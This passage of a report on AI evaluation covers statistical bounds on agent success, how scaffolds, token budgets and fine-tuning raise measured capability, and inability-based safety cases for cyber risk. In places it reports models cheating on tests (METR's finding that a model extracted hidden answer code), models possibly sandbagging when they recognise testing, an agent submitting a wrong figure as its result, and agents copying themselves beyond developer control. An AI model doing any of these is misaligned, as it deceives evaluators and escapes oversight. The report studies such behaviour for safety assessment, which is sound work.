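These bounds assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened before. The test cannot confirm this. The prepared starting point may be harder to work from than one the agent reaches itself, or the agent may learn from its failures. Several successes can also share a cause. For example, the agent might pass all four milestones only when a useful piece of software is available, which happens in 8.8% of deployments. Each milestone would have an 8.8% success rate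 when tested separately, but the agent would complete the whole task in 8.8% of deployments, not the 0.006% obtained by multiplying the four rates. The method also assumes that the agent must follow the listed milestones, which was false for the freon task.

### Extrapolating from a few runs to many

For tasks that an agent sometimes solves, testers can estimate pass@k directly only if they have at least k runs per task. For larger k, they have to estimate how the success probability p_i varies between tasks and calculate pass@k from that distribution. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of doing this on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, using data with 10,000 recorded attempts at each item.

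A common method fits a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic scales, but its predictions were often very inaccurate and sometimes exceeded 100%. An earlier method that fits a distribution to grouped success rates consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem. They also give the next attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, because pass@k at large k depends almost entirely on the hardest problems. Their predictions were the closest to the recorded results.

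The beta distribution assumes that an agent can solve every task at least occasionally. Every p_i lies strictly between 0 and 1, so predicted pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows, and the method cannot be used to detect a ceiling below 100%. Small samples are often not enough to tell whether such a ceiling exists either. Suppose an agent solves 20 of 100 tasks half the time and has made ten runs of each task. If the other 80 tasks are impossible, its pass@1000 is 20%. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving each of them per attempt, its pass@1000 is 71%, but there is a 45% chance that all 800 test runs of those tasks fail, giving an assessor the same results as if the tasks were impossible.

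The method also assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. It therefore does not cover an agent that reads the error message from its last attempt or an attacker who changes the request after each refusal. The tests used single replies from language models, so they do not show how well the method works for long agent runs.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Some harms can result from a single bad response among millions of different requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast such responses from the most dangerous requests in a small sample. For each sampled request, they measure the probability that the model produces the harmful behaviour. They then plot the ten highest probabilities on a scale where extreme values often fall on a straight line, and extend the line to estimate the highest probability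 among many more requests.

The researchers tested this forecasting method on attempts to get Claude models to give instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the success probability of the request most likely to succeed among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off.

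The method assumes that requests in deployment resemble those in the test. Attackers who adapt to the model's answers would break this assumption. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and gave no margin of error for individual forecasts. In most of their experiments, they could read the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. By contrast, testers would have to estimate an agent's probability of completing a long task from repeated runs, and if every run failed, they would have no trend to extrapolate.

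Importance sampling makes a rare behaviour more common in the test and then corrects for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does this by altering a model's internal activity so that it complies with harmful requests more often. Each harmful reply is then weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, which gives the right answer on average. Best-of-N sampling also uses help to produce rare successes, but its correction factor is wrong.

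The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. Such rare replies matter when users can retry a request. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples. Rewording a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

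These experiments involved replies to single requests. An agent's run can contain many thousands of tokens, and the run's weight is the product of one ratio per token. Over a long run, the weights can vary so much that one or two runs determine the whole estimate. Angell and colleagues can reduce the variation by using the altered model for only the first part of a reply, but an agent's decisive step may come much later.

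### A procedure for testers

The following steps produce a bound that someone else can check.

1. Decide whether the bound is for the tested tasks only or for a larger class. For a larger class, draw the tasks from it at random as far as possible.
2. Fix the number of tasks and runs before testing. Use many tasks, with a few repeats of each so that the results can show how strongly runs agree.
3. Give the agent the tools, time and budget that it would have in deployment, since weak elicitation makes the bound too low.
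4. Calculate the exact binomial bound from the effective number of runs. If nothing succeeds, give the bound for several values of ρ, including 1.
5. If that bound is too high to be useful, test milestones. Say whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure, and compare the milestone estimate with full runs on a similar task that the agent can complete.
6. State the number of attempts that the agent or an attacker could make in deployment, and calculate the chance of at least one success over all of them.

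The report should give the tasks and how the testers chose them, the number of runs per task, the budget for each run, the confidence level, and the method with its assumptions. Bjarnason and colleagues found that too few papers state even the number of runs.

An adequate statement might read: "The agent completed none of 30 randomly chosen tasks in one run each, with a limit of eight hours and $20 per run. The 95% upper bound on its success rate for such tasks is 9.5%, by the exact binomial method." If the testers had instead run three tasks ten times each, with no successes, they would have to report a bound somewhere between 9.5% and 63%, depending on the correlation between runs of the same task, which they could not measure.

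## Why measured maximums are often exceeded

If an agent fails all 30 tasks in a test that allows $20 per run, the upper bound on its success rate applies only to $20 runs in that scaffold. Someone who later spends $200 per run, or puts the same model in a better scaffold, may see it succeed far more often, and more runs under the old limits would not have revealed this. A test result is therefore only a lower limit on what a model can do, unless the elicitation (testers' effort to draw out its best performance) was as strong as anything users will later apply. This is hard to achieve because testers have a fixed budget and a deadline, while users can keep trying new methods for years.

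### The same model in different scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules by playing. The score depends partly on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's best scores in two harnesses on the same day, 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

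In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness preserved its private reasoning from one move to the next and replaced long histories with summaries (compaction). The table gives the scores by reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
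| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Stronger elicitation does not always cost more. Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, and the Provider Adapter run cost about $2,600 less.

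OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again on each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

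ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it allows a fair comparison between companies, and 62.7% is the right figure for that purpose. But it was never a limit on what Astra can do, because OpenAI offers the stronger settings to its customers. Mixing the two harnesses also distorts comparisons over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that press reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. In that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

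No scaffold is best for every model. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on CORE-Bench v1.1, whose 39 tasks require an agent to reproduce published research results from the original code and data. In the table, the developers' own scaffolds are Codex CLI for GPT-5.4 and Claude Code for the Opus models.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's own scaffold | OpenCode |
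| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% | 82.1% |

Some of these runs used different reasoning settings, but GPT-5.4's 51.3% and 94.9% runs used the same ones. Much of that gap came from how the agent reacted to problems. In one task in CORE-Agent, the links to the data were broken. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a figure from a different experimental condition. In Codex CLI, the same model ran the code, worked out why it crashed and fixed it.

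If the researchers had picked the best scaffold for each task afterwards, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 would both have scored 100%. Some of that gain is luck, because choosing the best of several runs raises the score even if the scaffolds are equally good. But the 100% score shows that both models could complete every task.

Adding a scaffold can also hide a model's ability. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B was better at writing a missing part of a program without a scaffold than with one that allowed ten steps. With a scaffold, it needed a limit of 75 steps to do as well as it did without one. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an older case in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with more elicitation. That gap is almost the same as the one between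 Devstral-2's two scaffolds.

### Larger budgets

Testers usually cap the number of tokens an agent may use in a run. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which is about five points per doubling. Runs with the 50-million cap cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so many attackers could afford them.

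In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They allowed 5 million to 30 million tokens per run, ten to a thousand times the usual budget, and up to 999 submissions. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A test with a small budget can therefore underestimate the newest models the most.

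The gains depend on the kind of work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that every model stopped improving on the medical benchmark HealthBench within its usual budget. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct. Scores from those runs are relevant to a programmer whose tests show at once whether a repair works, but they are too optimistic for a patient who can't check the answer to a medical question.

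A fixed token cap affects long tasks most. According to AISI, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week of work. If the cap is too low for the long tasks, the agent fails them regardless of its ability, and the test underestimates its time horizon. When AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the 80% time horizon of leading models on cybersecurity tasks rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

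If success is still rising when the tokens run out, the score is a lower limit on what the agent can achieve. A flat curve is better evidence that the agent has reached its maximum, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a timeout or step limit can also flatten the curve.

### Tools, further training and refusals

A new tool can raise a model's score even if it provides no new information. In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026), six models answered questions about patients whose records the researchers had altered. Five of the models scored 2.5 to 20.3 percentage points higher when they could look up the record one section at a time than when they worked from a chart in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved from fourth place to first. Even with the tool, the best score was only 27.3%.

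Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can teach a model to use tools it previously handled badly. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) describes Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the computation used for Toolformer's original training, so people who cannot afford to train a leading model may still be able to improve one.

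If a test counts refusals as failures, a model that refuses half of the dangerous tasks cannot score above 50% on them, even if it could do them all. A user may later find a wording that the model accepts, or remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Models may also deliberately underperform when they recognise that they are being tested, which would make a measured maximum too low.

### How a test counts cheating

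The measured maximum also depends on what counts as a success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting a flaw in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

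| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method is to count runs in which the model cheated as failures. This underestimates the model if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting these runs as successes gives the model credit for finding an answer that a real project wouldn't contain. Leaving them out removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval around the estimate is so wide.

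METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, based partly on OpenAI's results from other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend. This is reasonable, but an assessor who relies on the trend could miss a model that departs from it.

### A limit that newer models passed

AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, shows how quickly a newer model can exceed a measured maximum. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

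| Model | Results published | Average steps completed | Runs that finished the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | Not given | 3 of 10 |

Ten failures by Opus 4.6 put the 95% upper bound on its success rate at 26% under those test conditions, but that bound did not apply to the next model. The rise from three to six successes between the two versions of Mythos could be chance, but the newer version also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before. Both versions had the same name, so an assessor who waited for a new product before testing again would have missed the change.

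Even these results understate what the models can do. Mythos was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per run. The study behind this series, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found no token budget at which performance levelled off.

However, the simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders and the agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results are a lower limit on what the models can do against small, poorly defended networks, and AISI does not claim that the models could break into well-defended ones.

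### How fast horizons grow

Doubling times show how quickly a measured time horizon goes out of date. The estimates below are for 80% horizons, and the last two columns show the growth they imply.

| Tasks and estimate | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI's cybersecurity tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| AISI's cybersecurity tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
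| METR's software tasks, without Mythos | 4.2 months | 2.7 times | 7.2 times |
| METR's software tasks, with Mythos | 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |

In a year, a one-hour horizon would grow to about three hours at the slowest of these rates and eight hours at the fastest. AISI's February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. But Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did much better than both of AISI's trends predicted, and AISI could not tell whether this was a faster trend or a single jump. The estimates for the newest models also depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

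The growth rate of the time horizon also depends on the token budget. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million, which would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half. The larger budget also raised the horizon of the leading models about sevenfold, equal to a year of progress at a doubling time of 4.2 months. An assessor who uses a small budget may therefore underestimate these models by about a year of progress.

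### Why a saturated benchmark gives no limit

A benchmark is saturated when the leading agents score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. An agent that passes every task scores 100% whether it can barely do the hardest one or can do tasks ten times as long. The upper bound on its success rate is also 100%, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible rate.

Time horizons have the same problem when the test has too few long tasks, as METR's does for horizons above 16 hours. The longest task in AISI's cybersecurity set takes a person 12 hours. Mythos solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI says that without this cap, success rates are so high that it cannot calculate horizons. The cap makes the models comparable by making them fail more often, so horizons measured this way are a poor guide to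 what the models could do with a normal token limit.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the model has reached the limit of what three benchmarks can measure, with 98% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. These scores are a lower bound on Astra's ability at these kinds of tasks. ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed rules and clear goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world, so even a perfect score does not show that Astra can do everything else.

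Researchers usually replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one. Scores fall below 100% again, but the highest new score is only another measured maximum. A very low score on the new benchmark doesn't mean that later models will also do badly. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, but its successors scored 7.8% and then 62.7%, even in the Standard harness.

Nadgir and colleagues argue that a saturated benchmark is still useful for comparing cost and reliability. On CORE-Bench v1.1, GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.4's best score of 97.4% and cost roughly 60% less than GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. Five agents passed 93% of repeated runs but reported an average confidence of 32%. A research institute could use both results to choose an agent, but neither measures how difficult a task the agent can handle.

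### Whether tests can ever establish an upper limit

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests cannot establish upper limits on capability. A success proves that a model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong method, and the testers have no principled way to tell whether a better one exists. A model that can do most parts of a dangerous task may also learn the missing part from information in its prompt.

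The main example is GPT-4 Turbo on a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. It exploited 5% of one type in the original test. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The 100% is a pass@k score, so it isn't comparable to a single-attempt rate, but the 71% alone would have invalidated any safety argument based on the original result.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that no test can exclude every method that someone may later invent. But they accept that, in cases of deliberate misuse, attackers will probably fail to make a model do something dangerous if testers who are better at drawing out its abilities have failed. This gives an upper limit for attackers less skilled than the testers. Barnett and Thiergart do not extend it to AI systems that pursue harmful aims of their own, because such a system might use abilities that no tester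 had found.

To stay ahead of attackers, testers need advantages that attackers lack. They can use a version of the model that does not refuse requests, fine-tune it for the dangerous task and spend more on each run. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and access to the model's unedited reasoning.

These advantages last only while the developer keeps attackers from getting the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weights model to remove its refusals. In July 2026, UK AISI found that open-weights models were closer to the leading models than in 2025, when the gap was 6 to 10 months, but warned that they might take longer to match the recent jumps by Mythos and GPT-5.5.

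Developers can also leave a safety margin by introducing safeguards before a model tests as dangerous, but it is hard to decide how large the margin should be. If testers allow 2.5 million tokens and users can use 50 million, AISI's results imply a sevenfold margin in time horizon for the token budget alone, not counting better scaffolds. Barnett and Thiergart also recommend conservative thresholds, but doubt that early warning signs will always appear in time. A dangerous ability could emerge together with the simpler abilities that were expected to precede it.

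A forecast of later improvements would help to set the margin. Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt in 2023, using a measure called the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The gain from an improvement is how many times as much computation it would take to train an equally good model without it. Toolformer's gain was more than 20 on some tests, because it outperformed a model trained with about 20 times as much computation. Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5.

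These figures are a useful historical record but too rough to set a margin today. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' experiments, had little confidence in the individual estimates, and did not know how much several techniques combined would achieve. A gain on arithmetic is also weak evidence of a gain on computer security.

METR used a different kind of forecast when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already concluded that small improvements to models like GPT-5 were unlikely to let them automate AI research or copy themselves beyond human control. METR judged the new model to be such an improvement, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. This approach saves work when progress is steady, but it would have been a poor guide to Mythos, which far exceeded AISI's trends.

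Re-testing can catch improvements that a forecast misses, as AISI's second test of Mythos did. A better scaffold or cheaper tokens can justify a new test even if the model stays the same. But testers can find a new ability only after it exists, and if the weights are public by then, the developer can't withdraw the model.

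## Risks that require the agent to succeed

A criminal who uses an agent to break into a hospital's network gains little if the agent never gets in. An agent that tries to copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control does no harm that way if it always fails. In both cases the harm comes from the agent's success, so a low success rate can limit the harm. How much it does depends largely on facts that no benchmark measures, such as the number of attempts.

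### The inability argument

An inability argument concludes that a system is safe enough to deploy because, even without safeguards, it cannot do what the harm requires. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with control arguments, which rely on safeguards to stop a capable system from causing harm, and trustworthiness arguments, which rely on the system consistently not causing harm even though it could. Anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is implicitly making an inability argument, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*.

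For an agent with a measured limit, the argument needs six premises:

1. The harm occurs only if the agent completes a certain kind of task.
2. The benchmark is no harder than the real task, so the agent will succeed no more often in reality than in the test.
3. The upper bound on the success rate, q, comes from tests with elicitation as strong as anything the agent will get in use.
4. The number of attempts, N, is limited.
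5. Partial success and human help add little to the danger.
6. The bound stays valid for as long as the agent is in use.

If all six are true, the expected number of harmful successes is at most N × q. This bound doesn't follow if any of them is false, even if the testers measured q perfectly.

### Unfinished attacks and human help

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's safety testing, relies on something like the first premise when it states that severe harm "requires a chain of successful steps". This is a good reason for optimism about attacks that do no damage until the last step, but many attacks do damage earlier. An agent may copy a hospital's patient records even if it never gains full control of the network.

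An assessor can repair the premise by moving the finishing line to the first step that causes serious harm, and measuring how often the agent gets that far. The success rate may then be much higher. In AISI's simulated company network, Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the attack but completed 16 of its 32 steps on average. (An agent might also crash the hospital's systems by mistake, but that is a risk from failure and needs a separate estimate.)

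Human help can make a bigger difference. Suppose an attack has four stages, and the agent passes three of them 90% of the time but the fourth only 1% of the time. The agent alone completes the attack in 0.7% of attempts. If a person does the fourth stage, the attack succeeds 73% of the time.

This matters less if the people who want to carry out the attack can't do the difficult stage either. Testers can find out with a human uplift experiment, in which people attempt the task with and without the agent. Goemans and colleagues consider these experiments expensive and hard to do well, partly because volunteers may not be as determined as real attackers. But without them, a low success rate for the agent alone is weak evidence about what a person could do with it.

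### Tests that are harder than the real task

The second premise can fail because real attackers can choose their targets. Among thousands of companies, a few will have left a default password unchanged, and attacking one of them can be easier than passing a carefully designed test. The premise is more reliable when the real target is harder than the simulated one, which is often the case. AISI's networks had no active defenders, for example, so an agent that fails there would probably fail against the same network with defenders.

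Evaluators may also choose tasks that are too difficult. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure to release a system could lead evaluators to pick tasks it performs poorly on. They recommend that outsiders validate the choice of tasks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a checklist for such problems. In one of its examples, a team notices that its test task is particularly difficult and replaces it with an easier one.

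The third premise, on elicitation, fails if users have better scaffolds or larger budgets than the testers had. Goemans and colleagues propose matching the testers' effort to how capable the attacker is. Limited effort may be enough for a risk that involves only unsophisticated attackers. For the most capable attackers, testers should keep improving the prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little gain.

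Even this may not be enough against a state that can fine-tune the model on its secret collection of software vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the danger threshold low enough to allow for such advantages. The weaker standard for unsophisticated attackers is also risky, because they can download a powerful scaffold as soon as someone more skilled publishes it.

### Many attempts

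An agent with a 5% success rate will probably fail if it tries once. If it makes N independent attempts, each with success probability q, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)^N

With a q of 5% and 60 attempts, this is 95%. The table gives the chance for other values.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 60 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 40% | 95% | Almost 100% |
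| 1% | 10% | 45% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 10% |

To keep the chance of at least one success below 1% over 60 attempts, the success rate per attempt would have to be below about 1 in 6,000. Showing this directly would take about 18,000 independent test runs without a success.

Attempts are often not independent, because an agent that fails against a target once may fail against it every time. The next table compares three agents whose success rates all average 5% across many possible targets. In the middle column, the attacker picks one target at random and keeps trying.

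| Agent | 60 attempts at one target | One attempt at each of 60 targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has a 5% chance against every target | 95% | 95% |
| Succeeds half the time against 10% of targets, never against the rest | 10% | 95% |
| Always succeeds against 5% of targets, never against the rest | 5% | 95% |

The agent in the bottom row has a retry limit of 5%, and more attempts at the same target do not help it. This protects an organisation that the agent cannot break into, but does little to protect companies in general. The middle column applies to someone who wants the files of one particular ministry, and the last column to a criminal gang that will take a ransom from any company.

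If an assessor doesn't know how success varies between targets, the formula gives a cautious estimate. The chance of success from repeated attempts at one random target cannot exceed the formula's 95% unless the agent or the attacker learns from earlier failures.

Computing costs alone are unlikely to keep the number of attempts, N, small. In its guidance on protecting models from theft, the EU's code of practice for advanced AI defines a serious non-state attacker as a group that can spend up to €1 million on an operation. Runs in AISI's cybersecurity tests cost about $10 on average, and at that price €1 million would pay for roughly 100,000 attempts. Even a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about ten successes.

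The best defence of the fourth premise is that attackers face other obstacles. A failed attack may alert the target, and a company that runs the model on its own computers can close the accounts of people who misuse it. OpenAI reports that its automated systems look for unsafe patterns across conversations, which could catch someone who retries. The company's measures don't limit an attacker who has a copy of the model's weights, because that person can run the model without an account.

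For harm that an agent causes on its own, N is the number of runs in which it tries to cause that harm. If people run an agent a million times a day and it attempts to copy itself in 1 run in 100,000, it makes 3,650 attempts a year. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a year is 97%. The success rate may be higher than in tests if the agent acts only when it finds an easy opportunity.

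### From success to expected harm

Not every successful attack does damage, and the damage varies. If h is the probability that a success leads to harm, and S is the average severity of that harm, then

expected harm ≤ N × q × h × S

Suppose criminals make 60 attempts to break into companies, q is 5%, one break-in in ten leads to a financial loss, and the average loss is $2 million. The expected number of break-ins is at most three, and the expected harm is at most $600,000. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one loss is at most 26%.

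The bound on expected harm holds even if the attempts are not independent. If all 60 succeeded or failed together, perhaps because every company used the same software, there would be a 5% chance of 60 break-ins and otherwise none, so the average would still be three. A regulator who worries about rare disasters also needs to know whether the attempts are linked in this way, because the expected harm is the same either way.

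The result is an upper bound only if every factor is an upper bound. Testers can bound q by running the agent, but N, h and S depend on attackers and their targets, so they have to come from crime statistics or expert judgement. The factors can also be linked. The average loss across all companies will be too high a value for S if the agent succeeds mainly against small companies, and too low if attackers prepare more carefully when more money is at stake.

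Strict safety targets can be impractical to verify by testing alone. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses an illustrative threshold of a 1-in-10-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If people made 100 attempts a year and 1% of successes led to such an event, the agent's chance of success per attempt would have to be below 1 in 10 million. Showing this directly would take about 30 million runs without a success, which would cost $300 million at $10 per run. A developer with such a target would therefore need strong evidence that few people will try, or that success would rarely kill so many.

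### When the bound goes out of date

The sixth premise is difficult to defend because scaffolds improve after the test. To account for this, Buhl and colleagues add two buffers to the measured capability in their example. One covers a year of expected gains from better scaffolds and prompts, and the other covers additional training that uses over 10% as much computation as the original training. If later improvements use up the buffers, the developer must make a new safety case.

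This is better than assuming that nothing will change, but someone has to estimate how much a year of improvements will add, and that estimate could easily be too low. AISI's estimate of leading models' time horizon rose sevenfold when it just allowed them more tokens. Goemans and colleagues advise developers who plan to publish a model's weights to look further ahead in the original safety case.

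### A template for cyberattacks

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, based on evidence, that the risk of using a system in a particular setting is acceptable. Developers of nuclear plants, aircraft and other dangerous technology have written safety cases for decades. Goemans and colleagues produced a template for arguing that an AI system's risk is acceptable because the system is unable to help with cyberattacks. The template divides a broad claim about risk into claims narrow enough for a test to support.

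| Level | Example from the template |
| --- | --- |
| Overall claim | Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk |
| Risk model | The system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure |
| Proxy tasks | Exercises in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a test system |
| Threshold | With the system's help, the non-expert still performs below the level of a cybersecurity apprentice |
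| Evaluation | Automated tests, automated tests with human oversight, or experiments with people |

The developer has to justify each step from one level to the next. A low score on the exercises supports the overall claim only if the exercises predict success against real infrastructure and the threshold is set correctly. The template also lists defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, separate scores for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities may not show what a system can do when it combines the two.

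To keep the work manageable, developers test at least the risk models that require the simplest abilities, because a system that can't help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a difficult one. But the tasks that are hard for AI systems are not always the ones that are hard for people, so a developer should also test some attacks that seem too advanced for the system.

Tests cannot cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. For these, Goemans and colleagues propose that developers monitor how people use the system, revise the safety case if a new kind of attack appears, and take the system offline if necessary. They acknowledge that an attack could do damage before anyone reacts, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. This part of the safety case depends more on how the company behaves than on what the system is unable to do.

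The template also omits N. It covers whether a system makes an individual attacker more skilled, but Goemans and colleagues leave larger-scale and more frequent attacks to later research. A system that never raises a non-expert to the level of an apprentice could pass, even if it let an existing criminal attack 1,000 companies a week instead of ten. The template also excludes attacks that a system carries out on its own.

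Safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a more basic criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without its most important feature, which is that work on the case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not just because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. AI developers could similarly change a model's training to limit its knowledge of chemical or biological weapons.

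AI developers can't calculate a model's abilities from its design, the way an engineer can calculate the strength of a wing, so they will have to rely more on tests. But the criticism identifies a weakness in the inability argument. If a model fails a test and nobody knows why, better elicitation may get it to pass. If the developer also removed the relevant material from the training data, that gives a reason to expect the failure to last, although a user could still supply the material in a prompt.

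### Putting a number on confidence

The template's claims are either true or false, but a decision-maker also needs to know how likely they are to be true. Barrett and colleagues compare this with a weather forecast. A forecaster may predict sunshine, and past results may show that such forecasts are right 95% of the time. Similarly, the conclusion of a safety case may be that an attack is improbable, and that conclusion has its own probability of being right.

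The chance that a safety case is wrong can matter more than the risk estimated in it. Suppose the estimated chance of a serious attack is 0.1% a year, and the decision-maker is 95% confident in the safety case. If the chance of an attack is 10% a year when the case is wrong, the overall chance is about 0.6%, six times the estimate. Most of that risk comes from the possibility that the case is wrong, and more test runs of the same kind would do little to reduce it.

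To see whether developers could calculate such confidence, Barrett and colleagues worked through a small part of the cyber template, the claim that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This claim depends on three others, to which they gave purely illustrative probabilities.

| Supporting claim | Assumed probability |
| --- | --- |
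| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day | 0.6 |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day of finding that it is no longer safe | 0.8 |

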